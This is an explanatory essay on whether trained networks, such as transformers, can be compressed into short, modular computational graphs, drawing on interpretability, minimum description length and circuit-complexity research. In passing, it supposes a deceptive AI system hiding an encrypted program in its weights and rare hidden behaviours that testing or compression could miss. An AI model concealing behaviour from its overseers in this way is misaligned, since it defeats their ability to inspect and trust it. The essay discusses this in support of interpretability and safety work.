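# Can a trained neural network be rewritten as a short, modular computational graph?

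## What does it mean to rewrite a network as a short, modular graph?

An artificial neural network is a function built from a very large number of simple arithmetical steps. Engineers fix the layout of the steps, and training then sets the numbers used in them, called weights or parameters. It does this by repeatedly adjusting each number in the direction that lowers the network's error, or loss, on a set of examples. The finished network may recognise photographs or write software, but it is stored as a file of numbers with no comments or variable names. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm such a file contains. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into source code.

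Some researchers hope that the file storing a trained network is much longer than it has to be, and that a far smaller diagram, made of parts a person can understand one at a time, would describe the same calculation. Rimsky (2023), in *A framing for interpretability*, states outright that neural networks "can be represented as more compressed, modular computational graphs", though she calls the content of the post, published on the forum LessWrong on 14 November 2023, "rather handwavy and high-level". Testing the claim requires first defining "compressed" and "modular", and specifying what the graph represents.

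### Weights, activations and circuits

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input, so they change with the input. The network computes them in layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit (a neuron) multiplies the previous layer's activations by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

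Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every later layer reads from the stream, calculates something and adds the result back. Attention layers consist of several heads working in parallel, and they move information between token positions. MLP layers are made of neurons like the ones just described and work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. A head often uses only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can write to different parts of it and never interact.

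A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation, with nodes for the intermediate quantities and edges for the operations that link them. Every network already has one, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and uses parts with several unrelated meanings. The claim that a network can be rewritten as a short, modular graph must therefore be about a different graph of the same calculation.

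That idea comes most directly from the circuits programme, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out in *Zoom In* after long study of the image classifier InceptionV1. They proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Features joined by weights form a circuit, a part of the network's graph that carries out one behaviour. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

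In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. As a result, some neurons respond to unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can interpret that weight on its own.

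Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation. They remove part of the network, or fix it at zero or at its average value, and see whether the output changes. A description that passes these checks has some faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches the network's outputs or internal steps.

Olah and colleagues mainly studied small pieces of this kind, often with fewer than a dozen features, within the existing network. Rimsky's claim is more ambitious because it concerns a new, smaller graph for the whole network.

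### What counts as short

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the standard illustration, which compares two strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 over and over, so a one-line loop can print it. The second records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly just quotes it in full. The first string is compressible because it is regular, and the minimum description length principle treats finding a short description as finding the regularity.

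The length of a network's shortest description depends on the code used to write it. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, that length differs by at most a constant that does not grow with the data. The constant is negligible for long enough strings but can matter for short ones. No program can find the shortest program for every string, so in practice people choose a more limited code and look for the shortest description within it. Any figure for the size of a network's description is therefore relative to a code, and is an upper bound on the shortest possible length.

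Most descriptions are also imperfect, and the two-part code puts a price on imperfection. It splits the total in two:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number needed to record everything the model leaves unexplained; an outcome to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For example, when fitting scattered points, a straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to record, while a curve that passes through every point leaves no errors but takes many bits to describe. The best model minimises the sum of the two terms. For a rewritten network, the model is the graph and the data are the network's behaviour, so an unfaithful graph has a larger second term.

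Addition modulo 113 is a good example. It is ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 112, except that totals of 113 or more have 113 subtracted. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible values, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The program "(a+b)%113" computes any entry and is nine characters long, or 72 bits at eight bits per character.

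Leaving out the wrap-around and writing only "a+b" shortens the program by 48 bits. The shorter program is right on the 6,441 entries whose total is 112 or less and wrong on the other 6,328. Correcting it takes one bit per entry to mark which answers are wrong, plus 6.8 bits per wrong answer to give the correct value, for a total of about 56,000 bits.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this table. The dimensions they give (a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons) imply roughly 226,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 7.2 million bits. That is about eighty times the length of the table, so in this case a much shorter description of what the network computes certainly exists.

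Larger networks have no known correct answer to compare with, and their length is also harder to measure. Counting the bits in a model requires writing its weights to some finite precision, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms.

### What counts as modular

A module is a part of the network that one can understand largely on its own, either because it has few connections to the rest or because the network uses it only on some inputs. Simon (1962) described the first kind in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly across subsystems.

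His example is a building whose thick walls divide it into rooms, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at one temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it is affected only by their overall temperature. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. So modularity can itself make a description shorter, because the description can leave out most of the detail of how the parts interact.

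Repetition also makes shorter descriptions possible. Simon described a square of 64 letters in 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur in it and the larger blocks built from them. The names make the description easier to follow as well as shorter.

A short description need not be modular, as Rimsky's own comparison with code illustrates. Programmers often "minify" JavaScript before putting it on a website, removing the spacing and cutting every variable name to a letter or two. The minified file does the same job in fewer characters but is hard to read. Compressing it into a zip archive makes it even shorter, and unreadable. Good source code is readable because its author has split the work into functions that each do a limited job, with sensible names and not too many layers of abstraction, which usually makes the file longer. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that, among the many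 equivalent ways to write a transformer's computation, the most readable is probably not the most efficient.

The claim therefore has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a method that halves the storage a network needs may not make the network any easier to understand.

### Rimsky's case for optimism

For Rimsky, compression means choosing a signal one cares about and discarding the rest as noise. The number of "true" dimensions in the best networks depends on which idealised object one is looking for in the weights. Rimsky expects it to be smaller than the number of parameters for many interpretability questions, but doesn't claim that this holds under every sensible definition.

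Put like that, the first half of the claim is close to trivial, since any summary is short if one may discard enough. What gives it content is a further premise, that people have a good idea of which signals they care about, and Rimsky offers little support for it. Someone who wants to know how a model closes brackets can name the signal. Someone who wants to rule out every kind of dangerous behaviour perhaps cannot, because the behaviour might sit in what looked like noise. (Another reply, that a trained network is already the compressed form of a complicated world, is about how much slack the weights contain.)

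Testing a network on many inputs gives weak assurance if the input that triggers the bad behaviour is rare or unlike anything the testers tried. The motive for rewriting the network is that a compressed, modular version should make it easier to check properties of the function itself.

In theory, interpreting a network could be as hard as breaking a cipher, but Rimsky gives five reasons for expecting it to be easier. Two of them concern the researchers. First, they know what data the network learned from, and ordinary human concepts already compress that data well, so a search for structure in a language model can start from those concepts. Second, they can record every activation in the network and calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity affects another.

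The remaining reasons concern what training is likely to produce. The architecture and training settings rule out many functions and make others much more likely. The world the data describe is modular, or at least treating it as modular works well for people. Training is also greedy, since each step lowers the loss a little using only the local slope. It can therefore build up an algorithm whose pieces each help on their own, whether they work side by side or are added one after another, but it has no slope to follow toward an algorithm that is useless until every piece is in place.

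Simon had made much the same argument about evolution, with a parable of two watchmakers. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One must restart the whole watch after every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins these ten at a time, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things that arise step by step tend to have stable sub-assemblies, because those without them rarely get finished.

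None of the five reasons is a proof, and they do not all support the same conclusion. For example, greedy training in a modular world might yield a modular network whose modules match no human concept, while familiar concepts might help researchers pick out features even in a network with tangled connections. Simon also saw that the "modular world" reason could mislead. He wrote that if important systems are complex without being hierarchical, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. The world would then look modular partly because the modular parts are the ones people can see. In the worst case, a deceptive system has an encrypted program hidden in its weights, but Rimsky guesses that interpretation would still have been feasible earlier in training.

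The post also proposes a procedure, which for a transformer would go roughly as follows.

1. Cut the weights into segments, for instance one for each attention head and one for each MLP layer.
2. Treat each segment as a channel that reads part of the residual stream and writes to part of it, and compress its behaviour. One way is to approximate the segment by a linear map, using gradients and the activations that the training data produce, and keep only the few directions that account for most of its output.
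3. Join the compressed segments into a graph, by checking where the directions that one segment writes line up with the directions that another reads.
4. Run different kinds of data through the graph, see which nodes become active, and so discover circuits.

The second step distinguishes this approach from methods that look for an efficient code for a layer's activations under some general assumption, such as sparseness (few elements active at once). Those methods can ignore what later layers do with the activations. The first step looks like the weak one, because it assumes that the architecture's own divisions are good places to cut. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found computations in a small language model that span several attention heads. If a cut splits such a computation, each segment may compress well even though the graph that joins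 them does not.

### Four things one might compress

The claim is hard to judge partly because "compressing a network" can mean compressing any of at least four different objects. The modulo-113 network illustrates each.

| Object | What a description must reproduce | For addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights | The numbers in the file | About 226,000 numbers |
| The input-output function | The output on every possible input | "(a+b)%113" |
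| The function on a data distribution | The outputs on inputs that actually turn up | "a+b", if both numbers are always 56 or less |
| The computation on one input | The steps the network takes for that input | Whatever the network does to add, say, 70 and 80 |

A short code for the weights is also a short code for the function, since anyone who has the weights can run the network. But a code for the function may not specify the weights because, as Braun and colleagues note, different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, the nine characters "(a+b)%113" specify the trained network's function but not its weights. They don't specify its internal steps either. The network adds by rotating points around a circle, which nobody would guess from the expression.

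A short code for the weights may explain nothing about how the network works. Yang and colleagues discuss a scheme in which the sender never transmits any parameters. The receiver already has the inputs, the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, decodes the correct answers bit by bit, and retrains until the same network comes out. If the training run is exactly repeatable, this scheme reduces the 7.2 million bits of the modulo-113 network to a training script and a random seed, perhaps a few thousand characters. This compresses the weights, but someone who has the script knows no more than before about how the network adds.

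The difference between describing a function on all inputs and describing it only on a data distribution matters most for safety. If neither number in the data exceeds 56, "a+b" is a perfect description on that data, and there is no sign in the data that it fails on 6,328 other entries. Knowledge of the training data is one of Rimsky's reasons for expecting compression to be feasible. But a description that relies more on that data can guarantee less about rare or unfamiliar inputs, which were the reason for wanting the description. There may be a good compromise, but the post does not identify it.

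Braun and colleagues aim to minimise the description length of the computation on a single input. They split a network's weights into components and describe each input by the few components it needs. If there are C components and it takes α bits to record how much each one matters, listing all of them takes Cα bits. Listing only the active ones takes α + log₂ C bits each, because each entry must also identify its component. With 10,000 components, 16 bits of precision and 50 active components, the total falls from 160,000 bits to about 1,500.

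A network can have a short description on every input without having a short description overall, as a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. They invent one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and counts as active only there. Every input then has a description with exactly one component. For modulo 113, there would be 12,769 components, and naming the active one would take under 14 bits. Together the components only restate the original table, and one could build them without looking inside the network. To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require that ablating any combination of inactive components leave the output unchanged, a test the invented components would generally fail. They have not settled how strictly to enforce this requirement.

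Conversely, a compact function can require a long computation for each output, because description length measures the size of the program, not its running time. A program that prints the digits of π is short no matter how many digits it prints, but it goes through an enormous number of steps to reach the millionth digit.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the calculation that a network's parameters perform on an input, including the nonlinear steps. Their method instead shortens the list of parameters used on that input, which they regard as a proxy. They say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a computation is.

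## How far can a trained network be compressed, in bits?

One reply to Rimsky was that research on superposition suggests the opposite. A network that packs several features into each neuron seems to be short of capacity. The world is complicated, and training pushes a network to represent as much of it as possible, so the weights may already be compressed. If so, we are unlikely to find a much smaller graph.

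A trained network compresses its data, but the file that stores it can still be longer than necessary. Superposition is evidence that neurons are scarce, but a network with too few neurons can still take up more bits than it needs, because its file usually stores each weight in 16 or 32 bits. Measurements of how many of those bits matter vary a good deal with the method.

### Rounding and deleting weights

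The simplest test is to degrade the weights and measure the loss. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, so with 16 values each weight takes 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods use 4 bits per parameter or fewer with a minor drop in performance, although the methods it cites date from 2023 and 2024. About three quarters of a 16-bit file is therefore dispensable, which is enough to reject the strongest form of the objection.

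Pruning deletes weights. Qiu and colleagues note that in many pruning studies only a small fraction of the weights turned out to be necessary. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a routine form of pruning for large language models, supported by Nvidia's chips, that removes only about half the weights and roughly doubles the speed. The paper also cites a result about fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), in which adjusting only 200 numbers adapted RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to within 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. But this measures the size of a change to the network, and its relation to the size of the whole network is unclear.

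Rounding and deleting both start from the final values of the weights, so the length of the result grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a network with billions of weights that starts from random values and trains on a handful of examples. A random seed, the training script and those few examples would specify every weight exactly. Yet the weights look like noise, with few zeros and no simple pattern across rows and columns. Rounding can go only so far before the output changes, and even a file with one bit per weight would take up billions of bits.

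### Why many weights need few bits

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains where slack in the weights comes from. It starts from the fact that many settings of the weights give the same function. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. In a ReLU network, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. A description of the function does not need to distinguish between these settings.

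To count the bits, suppose that any setting will do if its loss is within ε of the trained network's loss. Let V(ε) be the fraction of all allowed settings that meet this tolerance. Each bit of a message can halve the space of possibilities, so it takes log₂(1/V(ε)) bits to single out the acceptable region. Watanabe's theory shows that V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε is small, which gives

bits ≈ λ log₂(1/ε)

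The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance is halved. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights. A direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ, and a direction in which the loss rises more slowly than that contributes less than one half. A network with many such directions can therefore have a λ far below d/2. At tolerance ε, the average is (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

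Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with two-weight models whose λ is 1, 1/2 or 1/4. The table uses simple loss functions with the same three values of λ. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 2⁻⁸ (1/256).

| Loss | Acceptable settings | Share of the square | λ | Bits for both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius 1/16 | About 1/326 | 1 | About 8 |
| w₁² | w₁ within 1/16 of zero, w₂ free | 1/16 | 1/2 | 4 |
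| w₁⁴ | w₁ within 1/4 of zero, w₂ free | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

All three models have two parameters, but the last needs an average of one bit per weight where the first needs four.

Urdshals and colleagues use this to work out the length of a two-part code. With n training examples, it makes sense to set the tolerance at about 1/n, because the data cannot separate models whose average losses differ by much less than that. They prove that a code exists whose redundancy (the number of bits it uses beyond what a sender who knew the true distribution would need) is

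Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 1 in all three rows of the table and 2 for a loss such as w₁²w₂², where two valleys cross. The last term stays bounded as n grows. For a model with a million weights and a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is 10 million bits, or ten bits per weight, if λ is half a million, and one bit per weight if λ is 50,000.

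The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Nobody can guarantee the second condition for human language. The theorem also does not give the size of λ for any real network.

### A test on the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues looked for the predicted link in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from many stages of training. For each checkpoint, they clipped the weights to the range that did the least damage and rounded them to evenly spaced levels. They then found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

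They estimated λ separately by moving the weights randomly near their trained values, with a pull back toward low loss, and recording the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates that the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss. Over long stretches of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated λ. Each linear fit explained at least 98% of the variation in the checkpoints they included in it.

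This result supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. Under the theory, λ is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. A straight line between λ and the number of levels itself is a different relationship, though the two may look alike over a narrow range. The theory also describes small ε, and the tolerance here is far too large. With ε at 0.5, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. Any scheme that rounds weights one at a time needs more than that, so the terms the formula leaves out must matter a great deal. Finally, λ and the number of levels both mostly rise during training, so they would be correlated even if they were only loosely linked.

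The estimates of λ shift with the settings of the random walk, and the one setting with a theoretical justification makes them unstable. The true values for large transformers are unknown. Other kinds of damage gave weaker results. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the link with λ mostly held, but it flattened out late in training for the largest model. When they deleted attention heads at random and retrained, the curves were too irregular to compare with λ.

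Regardless of how one interprets λ, later checkpoints generally needed finer rounding than earlier ones. A network uses more of its capacity as it trains, so the "already compressed" objection should be stronger for a heavily trained network than for a lightly trained one.

### Coding the training run

Another approach, called prequential coding, is to describe the training run instead of the trained network, as in the retraining scheme that Yang and colleagues discuss. For a language model, it works as follows.

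1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure.
2. The sender encodes the next batch of text using the network's current predictions, so tokens that the network expects take few bits.
3. Both of them train on that batch, which leaves them with identical networks again, and they move on to the next one.

The total length is the area under the training loss curve, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained network. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same text with the finished network's predictions gives an estimate of the network's share. This is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If a model trains on 2 billion tokens at an average loss of 5 bits per token and finishes at 4.5, the whole message is 10 billion bits and the network's share is 1 billion.

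The subtraction gives a number of bits but not a code of that length, because the sender cannot transmit the network's share alone. Yang and colleagues give this number some support by proving that, on average, this kind of difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training answers almost perfectly. In their tests on image classifiers, the measure closely tracked the gap between training and test performance. The proof does not cover language models, because no model can predict the next word of ordinary text almost perfectly.

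For the Pythia models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that the estimate grows as about 600,000 × √N bits, where N is the number of parameters. At 6.9 billion parameters this is about 50 billion bits, while quantization to 4 bits, a simpler method, gives 28 billion. But the size of the quantized file grows in direct proportion to N, so the estimate becomes the smaller of the two somewhere above 20 billion parameters. At a trillion parameters, the same formula gives 0.6 bits per parameter, but this is a long extrapolation, and the fitted exponent is uncertain by 0.1 either way.

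Prequential coding wastes bits because it reproduces the training text word for word, even though another sample of similar text would have produced an equally good network. Qiu and colleagues use this fact in requential coding, which trains a teacher network on real text. The student, which is the network to be compressed, generates text, and the sender uses the teacher to choose which of that text the student trains on.

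At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a random seed that the receiver also has. The sender picks one using a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. The receiver regenerates the same batch and trains on it, without needing the teacher. If the two networks make the same predictions, almost any candidate is acceptable, and its number takes very few bits. If only about one candidate in a thousand is acceptable, the number takes around 10 bits. The average number of bits per step is close to KL(teacher‖student), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The total code length is roughly the sum of these divergences over the whole run.

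Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or image pixels. The prequential code was longer than the 32-bit weights. The requential code took between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code, and totaled less than 4 bits per parameter on every dataset. For compute-optimal language models, which train on about 20 tokens per parameter, they report a rate near 1 bit per parameter. The table shows what these rates would mean for a model with a billion parameters.

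| Description | Bits per parameter | Total size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit weights | 32 | 4 GB | |
| Prequential estimate, from the Pythia fit | About 19 | 2.4 GB | *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* |
| 4-bit quantization | 4 | 500 MB | Qiu and colleagues |
| Requential code | About 1 | 125 MB | Qiu and colleagues |

Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, and this held while the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. It also held for ensembles that averaged the predictions of up to eight networks, where adding networks shortened the code even though it increased the total number of weights. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has learned. A network trained on random strings had a very short code, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

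A shorter code of this kind puts a tighter limit on how far the network's loss on unseen data can exceed its training loss. In the bound that Qiu and colleagues use, the largest term is (L ln 2 / D) × ln V, where L is the code length in bits, D the number of training tokens and V the vocabulary size. With 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this term is 1.5 nats per token for a code of 4 bits per parameter (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and about 0.4 nats for a code of 1 bit per parameter.

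The code describes an existing model only approximately, because it reproduces the student exactly but the student only approximates the teacher. The team calculates the length of the message instead of sending it, because finding an acceptable candidate takes time that grows exponentially with the divergence. The calculated length is an upper bound, since it counts everything the student learned during training, including what it later forgot.

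More importantly for Rimsky's claim, unpacking the code only gives back unreadable weights, as with the training script for the modulo-113 network. The 125 megabytes measure how much information a description must contain, but they are not a graph. A text file of that size would fill about 40,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page.

All these figures depend on average loss, which rare behaviour hardly affects. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies a close relative of the prequential estimate to fine-tuning, and uses toy models to explain why structure that a network learns on rare inputs contributes proportionally little to its expected performance. For example, if a hidden behaviour makes text 10 bits easier to predict, but only at one token in a billion, it saves 20 bits over 2 billion tokens. A compressed network could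 lose that behaviour with no visible change in its average loss.

### Simple rules that produce long models

It is tempting to think that if simple laws generate the data, a network that has learned the data must have a short description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this fails when the learner has limited computing power. They consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

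|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is the two-part code again, with the program P as the model and X as the data. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes the total code length. It measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can usefully extract. The second term measures how much of the data still looks random to that learner.

Finzi and colleagues' clearest examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

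Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel and the row has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and the epiplexity was low. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks made no progress. The epiplexity was also low, because a learner that can find no pattern has no structure to store. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

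All three rules are eight bits long. Unlike the other two, rule 54 produces rows with recurring shapes that travel and collide in partly predictable ways. A network without the computing power to apply the rule dozens of times can still improve its predictions by learning the shapes and what happens when they collide, but describing these takes far more bits than describing the rule.

In a further experiment, with 64 steps of rule 54, the team also let some models write out intermediate rows. This did not help at low computing budgets, where the description length of the best model grew with the budget. Past a certain budget, models that wrote out every fourth row did better, and the description length dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned to apply the rule itself.

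A simple world therefore may not produce simple networks. "Apply rule 54 sixty-four times" is a good short description of the data, but it would be a bad description of a network that predicts by tracking shapes. Even if the rule and the network gave nearly the same answers, the description would be wrong about the network's internal steps and probably about its mistakes. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about how to play well.

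Natural language seems to contain a lot of this kind of structure. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for epiplexity from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size and its training data. With their figures for language, the formula gives roughly 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing power. That is only 3 or 4% of the total information in the text, so a network that captured it would be a compressed version of its data. The estimate uses the prequential method, which typically gives results several times larger than the requential one, but even a fifth of it would fill 750,000 pages. A complete graph of such a network would be enormous even with no waste in it, and people could use it only if they could read one part without the rest.

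### Memorised facts

Some of what a network stores cannot be compressed because it has no structure. A random ten-digit telephone number takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits to specify, so if a network can recite a million such numbers, every faithful description of it must contain at least 33 million bits. Names, dates and quotations are more predictable than random digits, but part of each still cannot be deduced from anything else.

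A network can store about 4 bits per parameter, according to 2025 work by Morris and colleagues that Qiu and colleagues cite. At that rate, the largest Pythia model in the rounding tests, with 6.9 billion parameters, could store about 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes, which is enough for over 800 million random telephone numbers.

Capacity is only an upper limit. The minimum length of a description depends on what a particular network has memorised, and Qiu and colleagues say that modern models typically train far short of their capacity. Their figure of about 1 bit per parameter covers everything the student learned, including facts, so memorised facts can account for at most that much in those models. The figure comes from models that saw about 20 tokens per parameter, mostly without repetition. When the team trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing,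 and after roughly the first pass the extra length outweighed the gain in training loss. For small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, 4-bit quantization was competitive with the requential code, which suggests that such models have much less room for compression.

A network can store many facts without being hard to understand. A telephone directory has hundreds of pages, but one sentence explains how to use it. If a network kept its facts in something like a directory, a graph could show the lookup as a single module and list the entries in an appendix. We can't determine from these code lengths whether networks do that, because a bit counts the same whether it encodes a memorised fact or part of a general method.

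## Could a short description exist but be impossible to find?

A short, readable graph of a network could exist even if nobody had a practical way to find it. Factoring presents a similar problem. If a number is the product of two 300-digit primes, one multiplication is enough to check the factors, but no known method for ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time.

### The shortest program

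Finding the shortest program for a string is harder than factoring, because no program can do it for every string. Suppose a program of 100,000 bits could calculate the length of the shortest program for any string. Adding a few thousand bits could make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. But then a program of little more than 100,000 bits would print a string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Trying every short program doesn't solve the problem, because some programs never stop and no general test can identify them all.

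A limit on running time removes this obstacle, because one can then run every program up to a certain length, stop each one when its time is up, and keep the shortest that works. But the number of programs grows exponentially with length. The expression "(a+b)%113" is 72 bits long, and there are 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, strings of that length. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 150,000 years, and each further character multiplies the time by 256.

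The time limit also affects which description is best. A training script and a random seed are a short description of AlphaZero, but using them requires repeating the training run. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at this nonprofit, which studies the theory of explaining networks, suggests supplementing this description with a longer, faster program, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. A usable graph would presumably come somewhere in the middle of this series.

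Even checking a candidate description can be infeasible. One can check every entry of the modulo-113 table, but a network that reads black-and-white 28-by-28-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶. No one could test them all to confirm that a short program matches the network.

### The search for circuits

In practice, researchers look for a circuit inside the trained network rather than searching through all programs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard this narrower search is for multilayer perceptrons, which are made up only of neuron layers like those in a transformer's MLPs. In their main problem, a circuit is a subset of the neurons, with all the others removed. The task is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the full network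 on one given input.

This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no algorithm can find one efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. ("Efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.) If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls in a harder class, Σ₂ᵖ, where even checking a proposed circuit is hard.

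| What one looks for | On given inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential | Efficient | Open |
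| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Efficient | Open |

Accepting a circuit larger than the smallest one doesn't make the search much easier. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of it. The search remains hard even if the network is shallow, has few inputs and outputs, or has small weights.

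The fourth row of the table is easy because it can be solved by binary search. The search puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the output is preserved, it removes more neurons, and if not, it puts some back. Halving the range each time takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The search ends at a circuit that works but fails if one particular neuron is removed. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal, and it may still contain any number of useless neurons.

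*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that shows how weak this standard is. The network reads two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six parts calculate x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two bits differ. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. All six parts together are quasi-minimal because removing the first breaks the network, even though the sixth does nothing. The first three parts meet a stricter standard, since removing any one of them gives a wrong answer. But removing the second and third together still gives the right answer and leaves only one part, which is the true minimum.

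Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A popular method goes through a network and deletes each component whose removal makes little difference. It runs efficiently, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can look convincing on the test inputs and still contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

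These are worst-case results, so the networks people train may still be easy cases. Solvers for other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and one can translate the versions of this problem that concern given inputs into a form those solvers accept. Adolfi and colleagues judge that the evidence so far is against trained networks having internal structure that would make the search easier. That evidence seems weaker than the theorems, since circuits built from whole neurons could be large and inconsistent simply because superposition makes neurons the wrong parts to use. Rimsky's claim allows for new parts, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, but a free choice of parts also makes the search space much larger.

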